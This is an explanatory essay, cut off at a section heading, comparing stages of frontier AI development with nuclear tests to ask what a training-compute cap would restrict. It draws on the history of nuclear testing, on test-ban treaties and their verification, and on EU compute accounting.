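# Which Stage of AI Development Is the Equivalent of a Nuclear Test?

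## The question and the stages of AI development

A nuclear test is the explosion of a nuclear device to learn whether and how it works. A test ban is an agreement among states not to carry out some or all such explosions, though it leaves existing weapons in place. Since 2023, several writers on AI policy have proposed a comparable agreement for AI, a training cap, which would forbid any single training run above a stated amount of computation. A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does.

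*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the economy, that AI work is hard to detect, and that private companies play a large part in it. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two things compared are not closely alike, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson.

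*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, proposes a training cap and cites a test ban as a precedent. The ban is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, under which the United States, the Soviet Union and others gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The draft's notes also cite two treaties that are not test bans: the Washington Naval Treaty, which listed ships for scrapping by name, and the START treaty of 1991, which limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. These treaties restrict weapons at different stages, and the draft doesn't specify which of them a training cap resembles.

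It is hard to say which stage of AI development corresponds to the explosion in a nuclear test. The three candidates are the large training run, the capability evaluation (which measures what a trained model can do, usually to decide whether it is safe to use or release), and the first use or release of the finished model. Choosing among them requires knowing how developers make a model.

### How developers make a frontier model

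Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists the stages of their development in order but warns that these stages often overlap in practice.

In the first stage, developers and hired data workers collect text, images and other data, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material. This produces a dataset, but the model does not exist yet.

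Pretraining, the first and general phase of training, passes that dataset through a neural network. In a language model, the network predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This is repeated trillions of times over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, a set of weights that holds broad information and can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. The developer now knows how much computation the run used and how well the model predicts text it has not seen, but much less about what the model will be able to do after further work. People outside the company may not know that the run took place.

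Post-training covers the later phases, which shape and extend what the model can do. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones, using human judgments or, for mathematics and code, checks of whether an answer is correct. Developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets their specification, so the first capability evaluations come before the weights are final. Post-training produces a new set of weights, with which the model can hold a conversation, write software or carry out a task with tools.

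A capability evaluation records what a model did on a set of tasks and does not itself change the model's weights. The developer holds the fullest record, and how much outside evaluators learn depends on their access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap," meaning that results before release do not reliably predict a model's real-world performance or risks.

The developer then combines the model with other components to form a system. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. The developer's own staff are often the first to use the result. Internal use means a developer's use of its own model before or without public release, including for AI research. It gives the company experience with the model in real work, but the public and policymakers know least about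 this stage, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Release makes the model available to people outside the company that built it. In a closed release, they use the model through an app or a programming interface. The company keeps control of the weights, so it can still withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, the company cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. Either way, outsiders can begin to find abilities and faults that the evaluations missed.

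Development continues after that. Companies gather feedback, fine-tune the model again and connect it to new tools and databases without repeating the pretraining run, and capabilities can accumulate with each round. A model is therefore "finished" only in a loose sense, which matters for anyone who treats its completion as the equivalent of a nuclear test.

### Measuring a training run

Proposals for training caps usually set the limit in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a training run's FLOP count is the total number of these steps. Chip makers use the similar abbreviation FLOPS for operations per second, which is a measure of speed rather than a total.

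For a large language model of the usual kind a short formula gives the total. It appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the European Union's AI Act to developers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the individual weights) and D is the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters then takes about four more. The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every prediction. For models that use only part of the network for each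 token, P is roughly the number of parameters used per token.

Take an imagined model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed the run achieves gives the same total. The Commission puts the peak speed of an H100, a widely used Nvidia training chip, at 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would complete the imagined run in about 15 days. Someone who knows the number and type of chips and how long they ran can therefore estimate the size of a run without seeing the model.

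FLOP counts also appeal to regulators because they are available early. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which brings extra duties of evaluation and incident reporting. (The imagined model reaches 63 percent of that threshold.) Developers allocate their chips well in advance, so the Commission asks them to estimate total training compute before the large pretraining run starts. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. A regulator can therefore learn of a model before it exists, when its abilities can only be forecast.

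Training compute measures how much calculation went into training a model, not how capable the model is. Among the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one four times as large, trained on a third of the data, took about 1.8 × 10^23. The Commission describes training compute as an imperfect proxy for capability.

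The EU's rules on what computation to count are relevant to the question of the test because they separate computation that makes a model from computation that only helps people learn something. The total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples that the developer throws away. It excludes evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), because these are purely diagnostic. It also excludes exploratory experiments that improve a model only through lessons people learn. The rules count the large run as making a model, but the run serves both purposes, since it produces the weights and also shows the developer whether a design that worked at small scale works at full size.

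### Where arms control can act

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), define arms control as agreements between states to control the "research, development, production, fielding, or employment" of weapons. Fielding is putting a finished weapon into service, and employment is using it. Testing has no place of its own in the definition and presumably belongs to development. The longer study behind the article does treat restricted testing as a separate type of regulation: Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, catalog agreements from antiquity onward by what each one restrains. One treaty for each point, drawn from the two works, gives this list:

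| Point of control | Treaty | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Research and access to technology | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five recognized nuclear states |
| Testing | Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water |
| Production | Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Making, stockpiling and using antipersonnel mines |
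| Numbers held | New START (2011) | The size of the US and Russian nuclear arsenals |
| Fielding | Seabed Treaty (1971) | Placing nuclear weapons on the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone |
| Use | Geneva Protocol (1925) | Chemical and bacteriological warfare |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is in the first row because it targets the technology behind the weapon. It does not forbid nuclear science, and it permits nuclear power for peaceful purposes.

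The point of control also determines what inspectors look for. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors check accounts of nuclear material under nonproliferation treaties, satellites and site visits track weapons under arms limitation treaties, and sensors detect traces of explosions under test bans.

A state builds warheads one at a time, so it can agree to limit production, the number it holds, or both. AI fits the list awkwardly in this respect because, once a model is trained, further copies cost almost nothing. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of LLaMA, a language model that leaked onto the message board 4chan although Meta had tried to limit access to it. A ceiling on the number of copies held would be hard to enforce and would do little, which favors limits on training, testing, fielding or use instead.

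### What hangs on the answer

If the training run is the equivalent of a nuclear test, a cap on the size of training runs would prevent engineers from proving that a new design works. They could still invent network designs and training methods and try them at small scale, but they could not do the large run that shows whether the idea works. Existing models would stay in service, as existing warheads did under the test bans.

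If a training run is equivalent to building a bomb, a cap on training runs stops development itself. Developers would have no untested model in reserve, because the weights don't exist until the model is trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests this view by comparing AI training to uranium enrichment, which produces material for a reactor or a bomb but doesn't test anything. The comparison is based on inputs, since chips and uranium are both hard to produce and can be regulated. It is therefore a better guide to how governments might control training than to what developers learn from it.

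*The Closing Window* (2026) makes the aim of stopping development explicit. It is about preserving governments' ability to restrain frontier AI development, and it considers a regime centered on a ban on training runs above a compute threshold. Governments would also track chip production. Unlike the nuclear test bans, the regime would restrict research that raises general-purpose capabilities or makes it easier to spread a training run across distant sites.

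If release is the equivalent of a nuclear test, a training cap restricts more than a test ban did. A state under a test ban may still build and keep a warhead it has never exploded. The equivalent rule for AI would let a company train any model but not release it, whereas a training cap prevents a model that exceeds it from being built. Treating capability evaluation as the test gives the oddest result of the three, because a literal ban on evaluations would allow the model but forbid the measurement that might reveal its dangers.

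There is a case for controlling training whichever stage is the equivalent of a nuclear test. Lamberth and Scharre argue that control over chips works best at the training stage, because training a model takes far more computation than using it for a task. Once a model has spread, a government that controls chips has much less control over it. This argument may weaken with time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the size of a training run as a proxy for danger that works for now. It predicts that substantial danger will come from post-training and from running existing models, and that better algorithms will make smaller runs dangerous. According to *The Closing Window*, if catastrophically dangerous systems already existed, governments would also have to monitor inference compute (the computation spent on running trained models) and even small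 clusters of chips.

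## What nuclear tests were for, 1945 to 1992

The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) is the official list of American nuclear explosions from July 1945 to September 1992. It omits the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki because the United States used them to end a war. The Department counts a detonation as a test if its purpose was to prove that a weapon would work as designed, advance weapon design, determine a weapon's effects or verify its safety. *Reasons for Nuclear Testing* (Fetter, 1992) reviews the case for testing ahead of a possible complete ban. Its list of purposes also includes showing rivals a capability, maintaining confidence in stockpiled weapons and keeping weapon scientists in practice.

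The Department assigns each detonation one primary purpose:

| Purpose | US detonations |
|---|---|
| Weapons related (data on nuclear devices) | 890 |
| Weapons effects | 100 |
| Safety experiments | 88 |
| Plowshare (excavation and other civil uses) | 36 |
| Joint tests with the United Kingdom | 28 |
| Vela Uniform (research on detecting tests) | 7 |
| Total | 1,149 |

The weapons-related row combines trials of new designs with checks on old ones, so the table doesn't show how many tests were of each kind. There were more detonations than the 1,054 tests because 63 of the tests consisted of two or more explosions at once.

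The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 2,056 tests by eight countries. Its American figure is lower than the Department's because it counts 24 joint US-British tests as British.

| Country | Tests | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | July 1945 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 715 | August 1949 | October 1990 |
| France | 210 | February 1960 | January 1996 |
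| United Kingdom | 45 | October 1952 | November 1991 |
| China | 45 | October 1964 | July 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | October 2006 | September 2017 |
| India | 3 | May 1974 | May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 | May 1998 |

### Proving and improving designs

The first test, Trinity, took place on July 16, 1945, near Alamogordo, New Mexico. Scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, exploded a plutonium device on a 100-foot tower. They had already built the device but did not know whether its mechanism would work. It exploded with the force of 21,000 tons of TNT, or 21 kilotons. Twenty-four days later, on August 9, an American aircraft dropped a bomb of similar design and the same yield on Nagasaki.

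After the war, the United States tested mainly to develop new types of weapon. According to Fetter, most tests were for developing warheads for new missiles, aircraft and other delivery vehicles, and each new warhead needed at least half a dozen tests. The hydrogen bomb took years of testing. The U.S. Department of Energy lists the first thermonuclear test explosion in May 1951. The Mike test in the fall of 1952 reached 10.4 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), but its experimental device was far too large to serve as a weapon. An American aircraft did not drop a thermonuclear weapon in a test until May 1956.

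Fetter doubts that the United States needed so many new warheads. He argues that nearly all the weapon systems it deployed in the two decades before 1992 could have carried warheads from the existing stockpile. The MX missile, for example, could have used those of the older Minuteman III. He credits the physicist Richard Garwin with comparing warheads to astronauts, whom nobody redesigns for space travel. Some of the most useful improvements required no nuclear tests. Longer-range missiles let submarines hide in more of the ocean, and air-launched cruise missiles countered better Soviet air defenses. An arsenal could therefore become more capable without tests. New types of warhead did need them, and Fetter reports that nearly everyone agreed on this. The dispute was over whether new warheads were a good thing.

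Testing may be most useful to the states that have done the least of it. Experts expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the opportunity to catch up on nuclear knowledge (Losey, 2025, *Experts*).

### Safety, reliability and effects

Safety experiments addressed the worry that a crash or a fire might set off the conventional explosive inside a weapon and start a nuclear explosion. The best result was therefore no nuclear yield. Between November 1955 and January 1956 the United States ran four such experiments in Nevada. The U.S. Department of Energy lists their yields as zero for the first two, the equivalent of 36 grams of TNT for the third, and one ton for the fourth. Fetter counts about thirty accidents involving American nuclear weapons in aircraft, and in about a quarter of them the conventional explosive detonated. None produced an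 appreciable nuclear yield, but bomber crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 spread plutonium over wide areas.

Fetter distinguishes reliability from confidence. Reliability is how often a type of warhead performs as it should, and enough tests can measure it to any accuracy. Confidence is the belief, among the people responsible for the stockpile, that the weapons are reliable. Officials can have more or less confidence in a warhead than its reliability justifies. Deterrence depends on confidence, because an enemy is restrained by the expectation that the weapons will work.

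The American weapon laboratories said they could not keep warheads reliable without tests, citing past faults that tests had helped correct. Fetter replies that two thirds of those faults were design errors, which engineers found and fixed within four years of first production. He writes that a nuclear test uncovered an unsuspected problem in a stockpiled weapon only once. In the other cases, engineers already suspected the problem and used the test to assess it. They could also take warheads apart to inspect them, test components without a nuclear explosion, run computer models, or rebuild an aging warhead to its original specifications. Fetter concludes that the United States could do without testing, though weapon designers had testified on both sides. His figures suggest that tests played a small part in maintaining weapons once a design was established.

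Effects tests used nuclear explosions to study what the weapons would do to their targets. Planning for Operation Crossroads, the first postwar series, began within weeks of the end of the war, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989). In the summer of 1946, the United States exploded two devices similar to the Nagasaki bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, one in the air and one under water, with ships moored nearby. The design had already worked twice, and the Navy wanted to know what such a bomb would do to a fleet.

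Later effects tests moved underground. In a 1972 test, radiation from the explosion traveled 2,000 feet down a pipe to chambers holding the experiments, and fast-closing doors then stopped the debris. The equipment being tested was most often a nuclear warhead, which had to survive other nuclear explosions nearby. Fetter expected laboratory sources of X-rays and neutrons to replace some of this testing.

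### Showing rivals a capability

Fetter writes that the nuclear powers other than the United States carried out their first tests as much to inform the world as to check their designs. The Soviet Union fits this claim poorly, because it did not announce its first test, in August 1949. President Truman announced it after American aircraft had collected radioactive debris. The test still showed that the Soviet Union had built a bomb sooner than American intelligence expected. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear weapons policy at the funder Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that an American intelligence report earlier that year had put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at 1950 and the most likely date at mid-1953.

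India's 1974 test was a demonstration, although India called it a "peaceful nuclear explosive". According to Robichaud, it showed that countries aligned with neither Washington nor Moscow could get the bomb. Exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set guidelines for sensitive nuclear exports. The CIA listed ten more countries that might follow India.

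The Indian and Pakistani tests of May 1998 fall outside the period but show the same use of testing. India tested on May 11 and 13, and Pakistan on May 28 and 30. Fetter had written in 1992 that observers widely credited Pakistan with a nuclear capability, and Pakistan's tests publicly confirmed it.

Fetter explains that a government can choose to ignore a rival's suspected bomb, but after a visible test it may be unable to resist domestic pressure to build its own. Israel therefore had reason not to test, since a test would have encouraged Arab nuclear programs and put American aid at risk.

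### Weapons built without a test

The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, was the first of its design ever exploded. Trinity, the only earlier nuclear explosion, had tested the plutonium design. The uranium bomb's makers thought its mechanism was simple enough to use without a full test. It worked, with a yield of 15 kilotons.

South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them in 1989, as Robichaud notes. It had a nuclear arsenal by any ordinary standard, although it has no confirmed nuclear test to show that the weapons would have worked.

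Israel's case is less clear. Robichaud dates its first bomb to 1967, and Israel has never declared its arsenal. Fetter mentions reports that France shared data from its first test with Israeli scientists. If so, Israel benefited from a test without conducting one. On September 22, 1979, American satellites detected a signal over the South Atlantic that looked like a nuclear explosion of 2 to 4 kilotons. A White House panel concluded that it probably was not one, but other experts disagreed. The Arms Control Association leaves the event out of its totals because no government has officially determined that it was a test, but it cites strong evidence from independent experts that Israel was probably responsible, in cooperation with South Africa. Even if Israel did conduct a test in 1979, it reputedly had weapons as much as a decade earlier, and Fetter infers that the test may have been of a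 more advanced design.

The Hiroshima bomb is therefore the strongest evidence that a state can have a working nuclear weapon without testing it. Fetter argues that a country that can obtain weapons-grade uranium or plutonium can probably build a reliable first-generation bomb without a test, and that a shortage of that material holds most countries back. He cites reports that Sweden designed a bomb in the 1950s and had high confidence in it without a test.

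Confidence in an untested weapon depends partly on who has to be convinced. Fetter asks whether Iraq's military leaders would have taken their scientists' word that a bomb worked or demanded a demonstration. He expects countries to test if they have less technical experience or want advanced weapons for fighting a war, not just a basic deterrent. A country can therefore have a simple weapon without testing it, but a test often helps its leaders trust the weapon and is nearly indispensable for developing much more advanced ones.

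### Tests that were dangerous in themselves

Some dangers of testing came from the explosion itself, whatever the tester later did with the results. In 1942, three years before Trinity, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen, which would spread through the atmosphere if it could sustain itself. Hans Bethe and other physicists correctly calculated that the heated air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so any reaction would die out. They had to rely on calculation because a test that ignited the atmosphere would have killed everyone.

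Scientists underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954. The device, which used a new kind of fuel, produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 to 7, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. It was the largest American nuclear test, and its fallout spread over 7,000 square miles.

*The Bravo Accident*, an archived account, lists 239 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and 23 Japanese fishermen as having received significant exposure. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, counts about 665 overexposed islanders. That total evidently includes islanders the task force did not evacuate, since the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) counts only 236 evacuees. One of the fishermen, Aikichi Kuboyama,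 died that September of liver ailments that the radiation may have aggravated. Some of the islands remained uninhabitable for years.

The fishing boat was 14 miles outside the "Danger Area" that the US Navy had drawn around the site. The National Security Archive explains that the zone was meant to keep information from enemy nations, not to protect health, and that the crew had no warning of the test. After the test, the United States made the zone ten times larger.

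Historians disagree about why the fallout landed where it did. *The Bravo Accident* blames an unexpected shift in the wind, but also records that the task force had rated the weather outlook unfavorable the night before and moved its ships 50 miles farther out. The National Security Archive rejects the wind explanation and attributes the local fallout to how the explosion threw up debris from the reef. The size of a test was a poor guide to the harm it would do. The largest, a Soviet explosion of 50 megatons in 1961, did far less radiological damage than Bravo because its fireball never touched the ground.

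Bravo's planners had announced only that the United States would hold tests in the Pacific that year. The secret came out when the fishing boat returned to port two weeks later, and the protests that followed contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

### Six features of a nuclear test

These cases supply six features for judging whether a stage of AI development is equivalent to a nuclear test. Most of them have exceptions.

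1. A test reveals whether the design works. Trinity did this for the plutonium bomb. Effects tests such as Crossroads are an exception, because they used designs that had already worked.

2. A test is separate from making the weapon. The Manhattan Project had finished the Trinity device before exploding it, and South Africa made six warheads without a confirmed test.

3. A test is a discrete event, with a place and a time. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 needed a rule for counting simultaneous explosions. It treats several underground explosions as one test if they occur within a tenth of a second and inside a circle two kilometers across. Developing a warhead, by contrast, takes years and several tests.

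4. Outsiders can detect a test. American aircraft found debris from the Soviet explosion of 1949, and seismic stations pick up underground explosions. Very small or muffled tests are harder to find. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives that imitated a "decoupled" test, in which a large underground cavity weakens the shock that reaches the surrounding rock. The aim was to get better at spotting a kind of test that China is allegedly conducting in secret.

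5. A test is not itself fielding. The Mike device of 1952 never entered service, while the United States used the Hiroshima bomb without testing it. The closest approach to fielding came in trials of complete weapons. In July 1957 a fighter aircraft fired a nuclear-armed air-to-air rocket over Nevada, much as it would have done in combat, but there was no enemy and the shot put no weapon into service.

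6. A test can do harm while it happens. Bravo is the worst American case, and Kunkle and Ristvet call it the only American test to cause prompt harm to civilians. The danger was greatest in the open air, where countries conducted 528 of the tests in the Arms Control Association's count. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive material as well.

What a state loses by giving up nuclear tests depends on what the tests reveal and on their separation from making and deploying weapons. A ban is easier to enforce because each test is a discrete, detectable event. People outside the weapons program have a reason to demand a ban because tests can cause harm.

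A nuclear test also destroys the device tested. The tester keeps the data but has to build another device to have a weapon. A reliability test is therefore evidence about a type of warhead, never about the particular warhead that a missile will carry. A stage of AI development that leaves a working model behind differs from a nuclear test in this respect, even if it has all six features.

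## What nuclear test bans stopped, from 1958 to today

Between 1958 and 1996, governments agreed to four limits on nuclear testing. They began with a moratorium, a voluntary pause without a treaty. Later they banned tests everywhere except underground, capped the size of underground tests, and finally drew up a ban on every nuclear explosion. Yearly counts by the Arms Control Association show how many tests the two largest nuclear powers carried out in each period:

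| Period | Limit in effect | US tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1958 | None until late 1958 | 194 | 83 |
| 1959–1960 | Moratorium | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–1962 | None after September 1961 | 106 | 138 |
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty from October | 47 | 0 |
| 1964–1975 | Underground tests only | 433 | 214 |
| 1976–1992 | Underground tests up to 150 kilotons | 250 | 280 |

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

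The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom stopped testing in late 1958, as they opened negotiations on a permanent ban. They promised not to explode nuclear devices, but they could still design and build weapons. At Los Alamos, American scientists studied weapon safety with experiments that released nuclear energy equivalent to less than a pound of TNT, and the United States did not count these as tests.

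France had made no such promise and carried out its first three tests in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and completed 59 tests by the end of the year. It could hardly have done so unless its engineers had kept preparing devices during the pause. The United States carried out ten tests in 1961 and 96 in 1962. The moratorium delayed the testing of new designs by almost three years but did not stop the work leading up to it.

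### The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963

The three governments also discussed a ban on underground tests but could not agree on how to verify it. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it had lowered its request to seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. He feared that inspectors would spy, and he believed from earlier talks with American negotiators that Washington would accept about that number. The two sides also had not settled what inspectors could do on arrival, so agreeing on a number might not have produced a treaty.

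The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations with its own instruments. It allowed underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. France and China did not sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China did so until 1980.

Moving underground did not slow American testing. The United States carried out 314 tests from 1964 through 1970, more than its total of 300 through 1962. The Soviet Union carried out 110 tests in the same seven years, down from 197 between 1956 and 1962, but most of those earlier tests came in the rush after the moratorium. Soviet testing later picked up again, reaching 31 tests a year in 1978 and 1979.

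The weapons that entered service are better evidence of how fast weapons improved than test counts alone, because one design may need many tests. Around 1970 the United States deployed small new warheads that let one missile strike several targets, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. *30 years later* (2026), from IPPNW, an international physicians' group that opposes nuclear weapons, likewise describes underground testing as a way to continue developing new weapons. The treaty did stop some research. American scientists could no longer set off nuclear explosions at high altitude to study their effects on radar and electronics, as they had over the Pacific in 1962. The treaty's greatest benefit was to public health, since far less fallout reached the air.

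### The 150-kiloton limit of 1974

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 forbids underground weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons, about seven times the yield of the Nagasaki bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to individual explosions for civil purposes such as excavation, because these can also provide data for weapons. Of all the test bans, the 1974 treaty is the most similar to a cap on the size of AI training runs, because it limits the size of each test but allows any number of tests below that limit.

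The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to observe the limit from March 31, 1976, and the United States carried out several tests above it in the first weeks of that year. Afterward, designers could still develop warheads with yields above the limit by testing them at reduced yield. The W88, an American submarine warhead with a reported yield of 475 kilotons, entered service in the late 1980s. Its designers could not test it at full yield, so they had to infer part of its performance.

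The main dispute became how to measure yields. The treaty stalled in the US Senate over accusations of Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic signals, but the rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried those signals better than the rock under Nevada. A formula based on Nevada tests therefore made Soviet explosions look larger than they were.

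In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country took instruments to the other's test site and measured one explosion. One method used a cable in a hole near the device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the rate at which the cable shortened indicated the yield. In 1990 the governments agreed on detailed rules for such measurements, and the treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after they signed it.

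### The comprehensive ban of 1996

The Soviet Union announced a moratorium on nuclear tests in October 1991. The following year the US Congress imposed a nine-month pause on American tests, which President Clinton later extended, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. Negotiations on a worldwide treaty ran from 1994 to 1996 but ended without the consensus that the negotiating body in Geneva required, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on September 10, 1996.

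Parties to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) may not carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion." The text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), also forbids them to encourage or take part in anyone else's. Under the treaty, a state may still keep its warheads, build more, design new ones and test missiles. The preamble refers to "ending the development of advanced new types of nuclear weapons," but as an aim rather than a prohibition.

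The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have announced tests since the treaty's adoption, and none of them had signed it.

### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The CTBT does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States reads it as a "zero-yield" ban, a position it reached only after a long internal dispute. According to Péczeli and Goodwin's *Technical Issues in the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Ratification Debate* (2020), officials from all the American agencies concerned agreed in April 1993 to propose a one-kiloton limit. They were confident that monitors could detect violations at that level, and they wanted the treaty to last ten years at first, long enough to learn whether the country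 could maintain its weapons without tests.

The Washington Post revealed the plan on the morning that senior officials were to discuss it. Senators and campaigners objected, and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary argued for banning tests of any size. The directors of the weapons laboratories agreed to such a ban on condition that the government fund a strong program to replace testing, and Clinton then adopted it as his position in August 1995. State Department diplomats, rather than weapon scientists, then wrote the technical definition.

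Their definition depends on the chain reaction. When an atom of uranium or plutonium splits, it releases neutrons that can split further atoms. If each round of splitting causes more than the last, the reaction is supercritical and grows. If each round causes less, the reaction is subcritical and dies out. The American reading forbids any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. It applies to common weapon experiments as follows:

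| Experiment | What happens | Under the US reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrodynamic test | Explosives compress a substitute metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction | Allowed |
| Subcritical experiment | Explosives compress plutonium or uranium, but the chain reaction dies out | Allowed |
| Hydronuclear test | The reaction is briefly supercritical, with a yield of grams to kilograms of TNT | Forbidden |
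| Full nuclear test | The reaction produces a large nuclear explosion | Forbidden |

The United States conducts subcritical experiments underground in Nevada, where it once held full nuclear tests. From outside, these experiments are almost impossible to distinguish from hydronuclear tests, because both use explosives and nuclear material, and the explosives may release much more energy than the nuclear reaction. Péczeli and Goodwin conclude that the best check would be an observer in the room.

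Critics have argued since the 1990s that other countries may read the treaty differently. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, objected that the State Department's case for a zero-yield reading relied on past statements by diplomats and political leaders because the treaty does not define what it bans. Péczeli and Goodwin report that Russian weapon scientists said in the 1990s that anything undetectable was allowed. Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball counters in the group's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that all five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty understand the ban to cover any self-sustaining chain reaction. But a shared understanding is weaker protection than a written definition, since a government can more easily dispute what its negotiators meant.

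How much a country could gain by cheating on a test ban depends on the yield of its tests. According to a 2012 US National Academies report, summarized in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), hydronuclear tests would help mainly with safety, checking computer models and some simple fission designs. Tests below 100 tons could also help a country develop low-yield weapons. Between 100 tons and one kiloton, a country could improve some of its designs and prove that compact weapons work. Banning tests of any yield, rather than only those above one kiloton, therefore ruled out useful experiments, but outsiders cannot fully verify compliance.

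### Detecting violations

Work on the treaty's monitoring network began two decades before the treaty. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, made up largely of seismologists, to design a worldwide system for sharing earthquake data, although no comprehensive test ban existed yet. The group ran three large trials, and the last, which began in 1995, became the prototype for the treaty's network.

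The network, called the International Monitoring System, has more than 300 planned stations. Some detect shock waves in the ground, sound waves in the oceans or low-frequency sound in the air, while others collect radioactive particles and gases. Its designers aimed to detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere. In February 2026, Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organization, said the detection threshold was about 500 tons.

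The network can detect smaller explosions at a known test site, where analysts can compare a new signal with records of past explosions. Péczeli and Goodwin write that such comparisons may reveal an explosion of a few tons or less. But detecting a signal does not show whether it came from a nuclear explosion. Xenon gas that leaks from underground can prove that an explosion was nuclear, but countries have become better at containing it, and nuclear reactors and medical isotope factories also release xenon.

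Tests are harder to detect when they are decoupled, meaning set off in a large underground cavity that reduces their apparent yield. In 1960 researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that this could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 300. Liang cites a factor of 70 as the largest on record, from an American experiment in a salt dome, and estimates of 20 to 40 for harder rock, where a 300-ton test would look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. The tester would not know in advance how well the cavity would work, and satellites or spies could detect the digging.

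The CTBT provides for on-site inspections to settle doubtful cases. Members would vote on each request, so the treaty needs no annual quota of inspections like those the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over in 1963. Inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

### Whether simulation can replace testing

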